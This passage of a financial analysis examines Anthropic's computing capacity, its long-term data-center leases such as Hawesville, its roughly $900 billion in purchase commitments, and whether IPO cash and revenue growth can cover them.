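| Too low, rents the rest | 1,000 MW | 2,000 MW | $80 billion | $42 billion | $38 billion |
| Correct | 1,000 MW | 1,000 MW | $40 billion | $12 billion | $28 billion |
| Too high | 2,000 MW | 1,000 MW | $40 billion | $24 billion | $16 billion |

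The company that orders too little gives up $28 billion if it turns customers away, or $18 billion if it can rent the machines it lacks, while the one that orders too much loses $12 billion. With margins this high, ordering too little costs more in a single year than ordering too much.

The answer can change over several years. A shortage ends when new capacity arrives, though some customers may have left for a rival by then. Unneeded capacity costs another $12 billion every year until demand catches up or the contract ends. The company that orders too little still makes money, but one that ordered 4,000 MW and needed 1,000 MW would lose $8 billion a year and could go bankrupt.

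Anthropic has less room for error than the company in the example because it also pays for research. In the third quarter it earned about $1.70 for every dollar it spent on computing, while the company in the example earns $3.33 when its forecast is right.

### What Anthropic's leaders have said

In the February interview, Amodei described a "hellish demand prediction problem". Anthropic's revenue had grown tenfold every year, and another two years of that growth would take it from about $10 billion to $1 trillion by the end of 2027. He said he could not order computing on that assumption, because the company would go bankrupt if the growth came a year late or if revenue reached only $800 billion.

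The $800 billion example is extreme because it assumes that Anthropic would spend all its expected revenue on computing. A company that committed half its expected revenue could absorb some shortfall. The more realistic danger is a delay of a year or two, because the contracts last much longer.

Amodei said Anthropic had ordered enough computing for strong growth but not for "the full 10x a year". He accused some unnamed competitors of not understanding the risks they were taking. But Anthropic's plans were already large. When Dwarkesh Patel suggested that it might have 10 GW by 2027 or 2028, Amodei replied that those numbers were too small.

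Growth in 2026 has been close to the tenfold rate that Amodei declined to plan for. Another two months of 10% monthly growth would take run-rate revenue from $81 billion to $98 billion by the end of the year. Amodei had therefore knowingly accepted the risk of a computing shortage, and the shortage was worse because so much of the growth came before June.

Anthropic could not easily have had more machines in April 2026, because it would have had to order them between October 2024 and April 2025. Amodei puts the cost of computing at $10 billion to $15 billion per gigawatt a year, so even the 300 MW that SpaceX supplied in May would have cost at least $3 billion a year. Anthropic spent about $2.5 billion on cloud computing in all of 2024, according to a figure from The Information that Epoch AI uses. It would have had to more than double that spending to prepare for demand that did not yet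 exist.

Amodei also argued that AI companies lose money when they overestimate demand and make a profit when they underestimate it, because customers then use machines meant for research. The second quarter of 2026 fits this argument well, since Anthropic was short of computing and made an operating profit. The third quarter fits less well, because Anthropic paid so much for short-term machines that the shortage helped cause a loss. His model assumes that a company cannot end a shortage by buying more computing.

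Anthropic's conduct in the first half of 2026 was mostly consistent with his caution. Its purchase commitments grew about fivefold, from $54.6 billion to $265.6 billion, as did its run-rate revenue. Leases that had not yet started grew a little faster, by a factor of 6.4. Anthropic was ordering more because its sales had grown, rather than betting on growth that had not begun.

The deals since then seem less cautious. Revenue growth slowed in the summer, yet Anthropic signed with Lambda and Nscale in August and kept enlarging its SpaceX agreements into October. Anthropic can leave the SpaceX agreements at short notice, which limits their risk. The Lambda and Nscale contracts run for six years and make sense only if Anthropic expects growth to continue well into 2028.

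### How much does Anthropic run today?

Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic had about 1.4 GW of computing capacity running at the end of 2025, with a range of 1.0 to 1.9 GW. OpenAI had disclosed 1.9 GW. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (Epoch AI, 2026) puts Anthropic's chips at the equivalent of about 1.2 million Nvidia H100 GPUs and OpenAI's at about 1.7 million.

The 1.4 GW figure originally comes from OpenAI, which has a reason to make its rival look small. Epoch AI checked it against other evidence. Two Amazon campuses alone probably gave Anthropic the equivalent of 500,000 to 700,000 H100s, and it also rented many chips from Google. But Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud computing in 2025, which seems low for a company with about three quarters of OpenAI's capacity. Anthropic may have added much of its capacity late in the year, or paid less for Amazon's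 and Google's chips than OpenAI paid for Nvidia's.

Estimates for the end of 2026 differ more. OpenAI told investors in April that Anthropic would have 3 to 4 GW, according to Kim, in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*. In August, Dylan Patel expected both companies to exceed 5 GW. Adding up the known deliveries gives a figure closer to his:

| Capacity | Estimate |
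|---|---|
| Running at the end of 2025 | 1.4 GW |
| New Trainium capacity from Amazon | Nearly 1 GW |
| New TPU capacity from Google | About 1 GW |
| SpaceX, at full capacity in December | 1.1 to 1.6 GW |
| Total | 4.5 to 5 GW |

The SpaceX line assumes 800,000 GPUs at 1.4 to 2 kilowatts each. The total leaves out CoreWeave, Microsoft and the first building at Lake Mariner, but it assumes every delivery is on time. OpenAI's estimate was lower partly because it came before the SpaceX deal.

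Part of this capacity is at Amazon's New Carlisle campus for Anthropic, which could already draw about 1,037 MW in November 2026. That made it the largest AI data center that Epoch AI tracks, according to *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026).

### How much has it signed for?

The Information counted at least 14.8 GW of capacity that Anthropic signed for between October 2025 and early September 2026. With the 1.4 GW Anthropic already had, the total would be about 16 GW. Less than a quarter of the newly signed capacity is likely to be running by the end of 2026.

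That total is uncertain. Some of the agreements set only an upper limit, and the same megawatts can be counted twice if Anthropic signs one contract for chips and another for the building that will house them. Reported figures for the April agreement with Google and Broadcom also differ. It is usually estimated at 3.5 GW, but Anthropic put it at 5 GW in May, a difference almost four times the size of Hawesville.

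Anthropic had about $6 million of run-rate revenue per megawatt at the end of 2025 and $16 million to $20 million by October 2026, assuming it was running 4 to 5 GW by then. At the October ratio, it would use 16 GW when its run-rate revenue reached about $260 billion to $330 billion, three to four times the October figure. That would take 12 to 15 months if revenue grew 10% a month, probably before all the capacity arrived, but two years or more at 5% a month.

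The ratio could change in either direction. Dylan Patel estimates that new chips do three to five times as much work per watt as the previous generation, so each megawatt could serve more customers. Falling prices would reduce what each megawatt earns. He also warns that if AI companies hold back their best models for safety reasons, rivals will catch up with the models on sale and each megawatt will earn less.

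Other forecasts are well above 16 GW. 22V Research expects Anthropic to have more than 30 GW by the end of the decade, based partly on Broadcom's statement that Anthropic will need 5 GW in 2027 and 10 GW in 2028. OpenAI told its investors in April that it was planning for 30 GW by 2030 and that Anthropic was on a "meaningfully smaller curve". That is no longer true if 22V Research is right. Mowshowitz also thinks Anthropic will need more than it has signed for.

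### When does Hawesville arrive?

| Capacity | Size | Expected delivery |
|---|---|---|
| SpaceX, Colossus 1 | More than 300 MW | May 2026 |
| Amazon | Up to 5 GW | Nearly 1 GW by the end of 2026, the rest later |
| Microsoft | Up to 1 GW | From November 2026 |
| Google and Broadcom | 3.5 to 5 GW | From 2027 |
| River Bend | 245 MW | From the second quarter of 2027 |
| Hawesville | 401 MW | Second half of 2027 to second quarter of 2028 |
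| Nscale | About 460 MW | End of 2027 or first half of 2028 |

Hawesville will come online too late to help with the 2026 shortage, and its 401 MW is only about 2.7% of the capacity The Information counted. At October's ratio of revenue to capacity, it would support $6.5 billion to $8 billion of yearly revenue, but Anthropic's run-rate grew by $10 billion in October alone.

The lease still required a long forecast, because the campus's planned completion is about 22 months after the signing in July 2026. Over that time, revenue would grow about eightfold at 10% a month, or about threefold at 5%. In either case Anthropic would easily fill 401 MW. It would have trouble only if demand stopped growing or fell, and then the much larger contracts with Amazon and Google would be a bigger problem than Hawesville.

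## How much has Anthropic promised to pay, and can it afford it?

In the version of its prospectus dated 10 November 2026, Anthropic listed $900.9 billion of purchase commitments and leases, mostly for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Of that, $70.7 billion is due in the 12 months after 30 September 2026. This is slightly more than a year of revenue at the third-quarter rate, which was $17.0 billion for the quarter, or about $68 billion a year. Anthropic has enough cash to make these first-year payments. The payments become harder to meet in late 2027, when they rise to an average of about $117 billion a year.

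### Why the published totals differ

| Total | Counted by | Date in 2026 | What it includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| $517 billion | The Information | Early September | Deals signed over 11 months |
| $542 billion to $567 billion | Forlini | 26 October | $417 billion of contracts, plus TPUs for 2028 to 2031 |
| Up to $750 billion | Kahn | 26 October | Cloud contracts and chip leases |
| About $800 billion | Mowshowitz | 28 October | Rough total from the prospectus |
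| $895.4 billion | Anthropic | 2 November | All purchase commitments and leases |
| $900.9 billion | Anthropic | 10 November | The same, updated |

The Information made its count before Anthropic published its prospectus, when the known value of the SpaceX deal was nearly $45 billion. The prospectus later put the deal's maximum at $120.5 billion, which alone would add about $75 billion to the count.

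Forlini's total adds $417 billion of contracts to the $125 billion to $150 billion that Anthropic expects to pay for TPUs delivered between 2028 and 2031. Forlini dates the $417 billion to 31 December 2025, but Global Data Center Hub puts Anthropic's commitments on that day at only about $105 billion. The $417 billion probably includes contracts signed later.

Kahn starts with at least $475 billion of cloud contracts. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX account for $389.9 billion of that, and Nscale and Lambda account for most of the rest. Anthropic will also pay Broadcom about $125.2 billion over five years to lease chips. Adding the lease payments and the upper estimate for the later TPUs to the cloud contracts gives $750 billion, which is probably how Kahn reached the total.

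Parekh (2026), in *AI*, gave the same total five days earlier, using a draft of the prospectus. The match is partly a coincidence, because the draft had more than $160 billion for Broadcom's chips and only $31 billion for Microsoft, compared with $44.9 billion for Microsoft in the published version.

The October prospectus left the overall total blank, and a week later Anthropic filled it in as $895.4 billion. According to Rijo, this covers purchase commitments and leases signed up to 30 September and after it. The cloud contracts and chip leases described above account for about $600 billion, even with SpaceX counted at its maximum. At least $290 billion must therefore be for other things, such as data center buildings, power and smaller suppliers.

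The later TPUs may also be in that remainder. Zinner notes that Anthropic left them out of its table of contractual commitments. If the $900.9 billion also excludes them, Anthropic expects to pay more than $1 trillion in total.

### Purchase commitments and leases that have not started

The total combines two kinds of promise. One is a purchase commitment, a fixed or minimum amount that Anthropic must pay a supplier under a signed contract, such as the $110.0 billion minimum for Amazon. It usually becomes a cost only as the supplier delivers the service.

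A lease has "not yet commenced" if Anthropic has signed it but has not yet received the building or equipment. Anthropic describes such leases in the notes to its accounts but does not record them as debts until they start. It must then add a liability to its balance sheet equal to the present value of the future rent. At the 8% discount rate used earlier, Hawesville's $19 billion would appear as roughly $9 billion.

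In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's purchase commitments rose from $54.6 billion to about $265.6 billion, and its commitments for leases that had not yet started rose from about $50.2 billion to about $321.4 billion. After 30 June, new and amended agreements added roughly $245 billion of minimum payments.

These three amounts add up to $832 billion, but Global Data Center Hub warns that the measures in the prospectus overlap. They may overlap because a cloud contract can count partly as a lease if it reserves particular machines for one customer. A contract enlarged after June could also appear in more than one figure. Anthropic's own total is therefore a better guide than adding the amounts together.

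The growth in Anthropic's promised payments is less alarming because its revenue grew about as much, roughly ninefold. The two amounts for the end of 2025 add up to about $105 billion, or between 11 and 12 times run-rate revenue at the time. The November total is about 11 times the October run-rate of $81 billion. But a 10% shortfall in revenue would now be about $8 billion a year, compared with $0.9 billion at the end of 2025.

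### Does the total include Hawesville?

Anthropic signed the Hawesville lease on 6 July, six days after the date of the June figures, so the lease should be part of the $245 billion added afterwards. Its $19 billion of rent is about 8% of that amount and 2.1% of the $900.9 billion.

The reported payment and lease dates may not quite match. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic expects to pay "substantially all" of the later commitments between 2031 and 2045. But according to Cape Fear Advisors, TeraWulf's July filing schedules the campus for delivery across 2027 and 2028, so a 20-year lease would end in 2047 or 2048.

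The total very probably includes the Hawesville lease, since Anthropic had signed it by 30 September and TeraWulf had not handed over any of the buildings. If the rent rises by about 2.7% a year, Anthropic will owe $2 billion to $3 billion of it after 2045. That is about 0.3% of the total, small enough for "substantially all" to be accurate.

Even so, the total would include only part of Hawesville's cost. Lease accounting generally leaves out charges that vary with use, such as electricity, and extensions the tenant may not take up. The total would include the first $10 billion of computers only if Anthropic has already ordered them, and it would leave out the replacements Anthropic will need in the 2030s.

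### When the payments are due

EconoTimes reports that Anthropic expects $451.6 billion of the commitments to fall before the end of 2030. If that includes the first year's $70.7 billion, the schedule looks like this:

| Period | Amount | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $70.7 billion | $71 billion |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | $380.9 billion | $117 billion |
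| 2031 onwards, mostly by 2045 | $449.3 billion | About $30 billion |

Scheduled payments fall after 2030 because the chip leases and cloud minimums run out between then and 2036. The payments left after that are probably mostly for buildings and power. Anthropic will have to order new chips to put in those buildings, so its actual payments will not fall as the schedule suggests.

The Hawesville lease adds little to Anthropic's payments in the early years. Little or none of the rent is due by September 2027, and a starting rent of about $730 million a year would be 0.6% of the average annual payments through 2030.

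The first year's total probably leaves out some payments to SpaceX. In the 2 November version, which had a first-year total of $69.8 billion, Cape Fear Advisors put payments for longer-term contracts at about $45.8 billion and those for conditional or cancellable contracts at $4.3 billion. The remaining $19.7 billion or so is close to what Anthropic would owe SpaceX if it left both agreements as early as possible. Keeping the machines at the full rate from December 2026 to September 2027 would cost $31 billion, raising the first-year total by at least $11 billion.

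### Revenue and operating results

Anthropic spent 160% of its revenue on computing and infrastructure in 2025. The share fell to 55% in the first half of 2026 but rose again in the third quarter. Subtracting the second quarter from the first-half results gives the first:

| 2026 | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4.7 billion | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
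| Computing and infrastructure | $3.3 billion | $5.6 billion | $9.9 billion |
| Share of revenue | About 71% | 48% | 58% |
| Operating profit or loss | Loss of $1.7 billion | Profit of $1.0 billion | Loss of $0.6 billion |

The third-quarter loss came mainly from expensive short-term computing and a non-cash donation charge. In the prospectus, Anthropic attributes the earlier improvement to revenue growing faster than the cost of capacity it had already committed to. The same fixed costs would hurt it if sales fell. If third-quarter revenue had been 20% lower with the same computing bill, computing would have taken 73% of revenue.

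Anthropic also reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half, but this is a poor measure of whether it can pay its suppliers. Amazon's convertible notes become more valuable when Anthropic does, and Anthropic has to record the increase as a charge, which uses no cash. Cape Fear Advisors put that charge at $94.3 billion for the first nine months of 2026. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic's cash flow in the first half was positive, at $3.9 billion.

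Anthropic's revenue has to keep growing for it to meet its commitments comfortably. To keep spending on computing at 58% of revenue, it would need to bring in about $122 billion in the year to September 2027. Revenue would have to grow about 7% a month from October's level to reach that. It grew about 10% a month over the summer and 14% in October. Anthropic would then need revenue of about $200 billion a year between late 2027 and 2030.

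Cape Fear Advisors calculate two revenue paths for the four quarters after September. If revenue keeps growing by 47% a quarter, it will total $193.6 billion, and the $70.7 billion of payments will take 37% of it. If growth keeps slowing as sharply as it did in the third quarter, revenue will total $81.7 billion, and the payments will take 87% of it. October's revenue run-rate was slightly above the slower path.

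### Cash and the share offering

Anthropic can spend more than it earns for some time because it has raised a lot of money from investors. Mowshowitz counts $141 billion by late October, of which Anthropic still had $131 billion.

Anthropic then sold more shares in its IPO than it had planned, at a higher price. On 17 November, it was offering 825 million shares at an estimated $70 to $78 each. It set the price at $83 the next day, according to AP's *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). The offering raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). At $83 a share, that is about 980 million shares.

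Seven of Anthropic's suppliers bought another $26.0 billion of shares at the same price, according to Cape Fear Advisors. Some of the money from the public offering went to the banks and to existing shareholders, who had planned to sell about 24 million shares. Anthropic probably received about $105 billion from the two sales, which would bring its cash to roughly $235 billion, more than three times the payments due in the first year.

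Anthropic could raise more by selling stock if its share price holds. The shares closed their first day at just over $97 (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). At that price, issuing 5% more shares would raise about $64 billion. Amazon and Google have also promised funding, and Broadcom will let Anthropic postpone up to $42 billion of rent.

These sources would be least reliable if demand for Claude fell, which is when Anthropic would need them most. A fall in demand would lower the share price and could delay Google's money. Cash already in the bank is a better measure of what Anthropic can afford.

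### How long would the cash last?

The table below tests $235 billion of cash against three levels of revenue. It assumes that Anthropic makes every scheduled payment, orders no more computing and raises no more money. It also assumes that Anthropic's other costs stay at about $23 billion a year, the third-quarter rate without the donation charge.

| Yearly revenue from October 2026 | Shortfall in first year | Yearly shortfall after that | Result |
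|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at $81 billion | $12 billion | $59 billion | About $30 billion left at the end of 2030 |
| Falls by a third, to $54 billion | $39 billion | $86 billion | Cash runs out around the start of 2030 |
| Falls by half, to about $40 billion | $53 billion | $99 billion | Cash runs out in mid-2029 |

Anthropic could therefore survive four years without growth, a stronger position than readers might expect from the $900.9 billion headline figure, but it would have spent most of its money on computing it did not need. If that total leaves out the later TPUs, they could add up to $150 billion in costs between 2028 and 2031, and Anthropic would run out of cash even if revenue stayed level.

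The calculation is pessimistic in some ways, because Anthropic would cut other costs, cancel what it could and try to renegotiate the rest. About $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion counted on 2 November was conditional or could be cancelled, which leaves about $682 billion of firmer promises.

### Short customer contracts, long leases

Kahn's main criticism is that Anthropic can't get out of its computing deals, even though its customers can stop buying from it. At the end of June, customers had signed for only about $10.8 billion of services that Anthropic had not yet delivered. That would cover 15% of the first year's payments and 1.2% of the total. Anthropic says in the prospectus that it must expand revenue "rapidly" to meet its commitments.

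Some of the current revenue may also be temporary. Anthropic estimates that 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers that violated its usage policy. That is about $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion, and Anthropic would lose some of it by enforcing the policy.

Anthropic's supporters can point to customers' behavior rather than their contract terms. Rijo reports that net revenue retention was about 900% at the end of September, meaning customers from a year earlier were spending about nine times as much. More than 1,900 customers had each paid at least $1 million over the previous 12 months. Replacing Claude also takes time for a company that has built it into its software.

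But Claude's competitors are good enough that many customers could switch if prices or quality changed. The retention figure covers a year in which spending on AI grew everywhere, so it is weak evidence of what customers would do in a downturn.

Dario Amodei says Anthropic plans for this risk. At the DealBook Summit in December 2025, he said the company bases its orders on a scenario near the 10th percentile, meaning it expects growth to be higher about nine times out of ten. Revenue in 2026 did turn out far higher. However, Anthropic has since made almost nine times as many promises, and the scenario behind the newer ones is not public.

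Critics also object that a 20-year lease outlasts several generations of computers. A building designed for the chips of 2027 may not have enough cooling or strong enough floors for the chips of 2040.

The main reply, from Global Data Center Hub, is that a finished building can house newer chips. A building with a power connection should keep much of its value even if parts of it need rebuilding. This argument is more convincing for Hawesville, which has a large grid connection, than for a campus that depends on its own gas plant.

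Anthropic might also sublet space it did not need. Other companies competed for Hawesville, and few data centers are vacant. If Anthropic sublet the campus for 30% less than its own average rent, it would lose about $285 million a year instead of $950 million. It is unclear whether the lease allows this. Subletting would work badly if demand for AI fell across the industry, because other companies would be trying to get rid of space at the same time.

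Another reply is that the payments start at different times. The leases that had not started by the end of June begin between 2026 and 2028, and Sean points out that Anthropic pays the cloud companies only as they deliver capacity. So if a campus is late, Anthropic has less computing power than it planned but doesn't pay rent for the missing capacity.

Some contracts may never start. Nearly all the payments under the conditional and cancellable contracts are due after September 2027. Nscale has promised only its "best efforts" to find financing, and about $34.9 billion of the Lambda commitment ends if Lambda doesn't secure its building. Musk wrote on X in October that lenders had almost stopped financing companies that depend on AI data centers, and predicted "guppy-level death and consolidation" among neoclouds.

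Musk has an interest in this, since SpaceX rents out competing capacity. If he is right, Anthropic's total bill will shrink, but the company may have to keep paying SpaceX's high prices. Either company could also end the SpaceX deal months before most of the replacement capacity is due. Staggered dates help Anthropic if demand is weak but could leave it short of computers if demand is strong.

### Who loses if Anthropic stops paying?

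Anthropic's shareholders would lose first, including Amazon and Google. Among suppliers, the damage would depend on how much they rely on Anthropic. Cape Fear Advisors compare the yearly value of its contracts with each supplier's revenue:

| Supplier | Anthropic's contracts as a share of revenue |
|---|---|
| Nscale | About 2,300% |
| SpaceX | 63% |
| Broadcom | 39% |
| Akamai | 39% |
| Alphabet (Google) | 4.1% |
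| Microsoft | 2.1% |
| Amazon | 1.5% |

Akamai, which runs a network that speeds up websites, has a contract worth about $11.6 billion over seven years. TeraWulf would be near the top of the table by a similar measure, because Hawesville's average rent is about three times the company's annualized revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

Amazon has some extra protection because, when its convertible notes mature, it can recover the money it lent through them by paying Anthropic less under certain commercial agreements. Broadcom is much more exposed through its guarantees and notes.

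If Anthropic failed, who would lose money at Hawesville would depend on when it happened. If the buildings were still unfinished, TeraWulf and its bondholders would have to find another tenant for the campus. If Google's guarantee were in force, Google would bear part of the loss.

TeraWulf expects a strong credit rating for Anthropic to end the guarantee in 2028. If that happens, TeraWulf and its lenders would depend on Anthropic alone for up to 19 more years of rent. They would take back most of the long-term risk, because a good rating in 2028 is weak evidence that an AI company can pay its bills in 2045.
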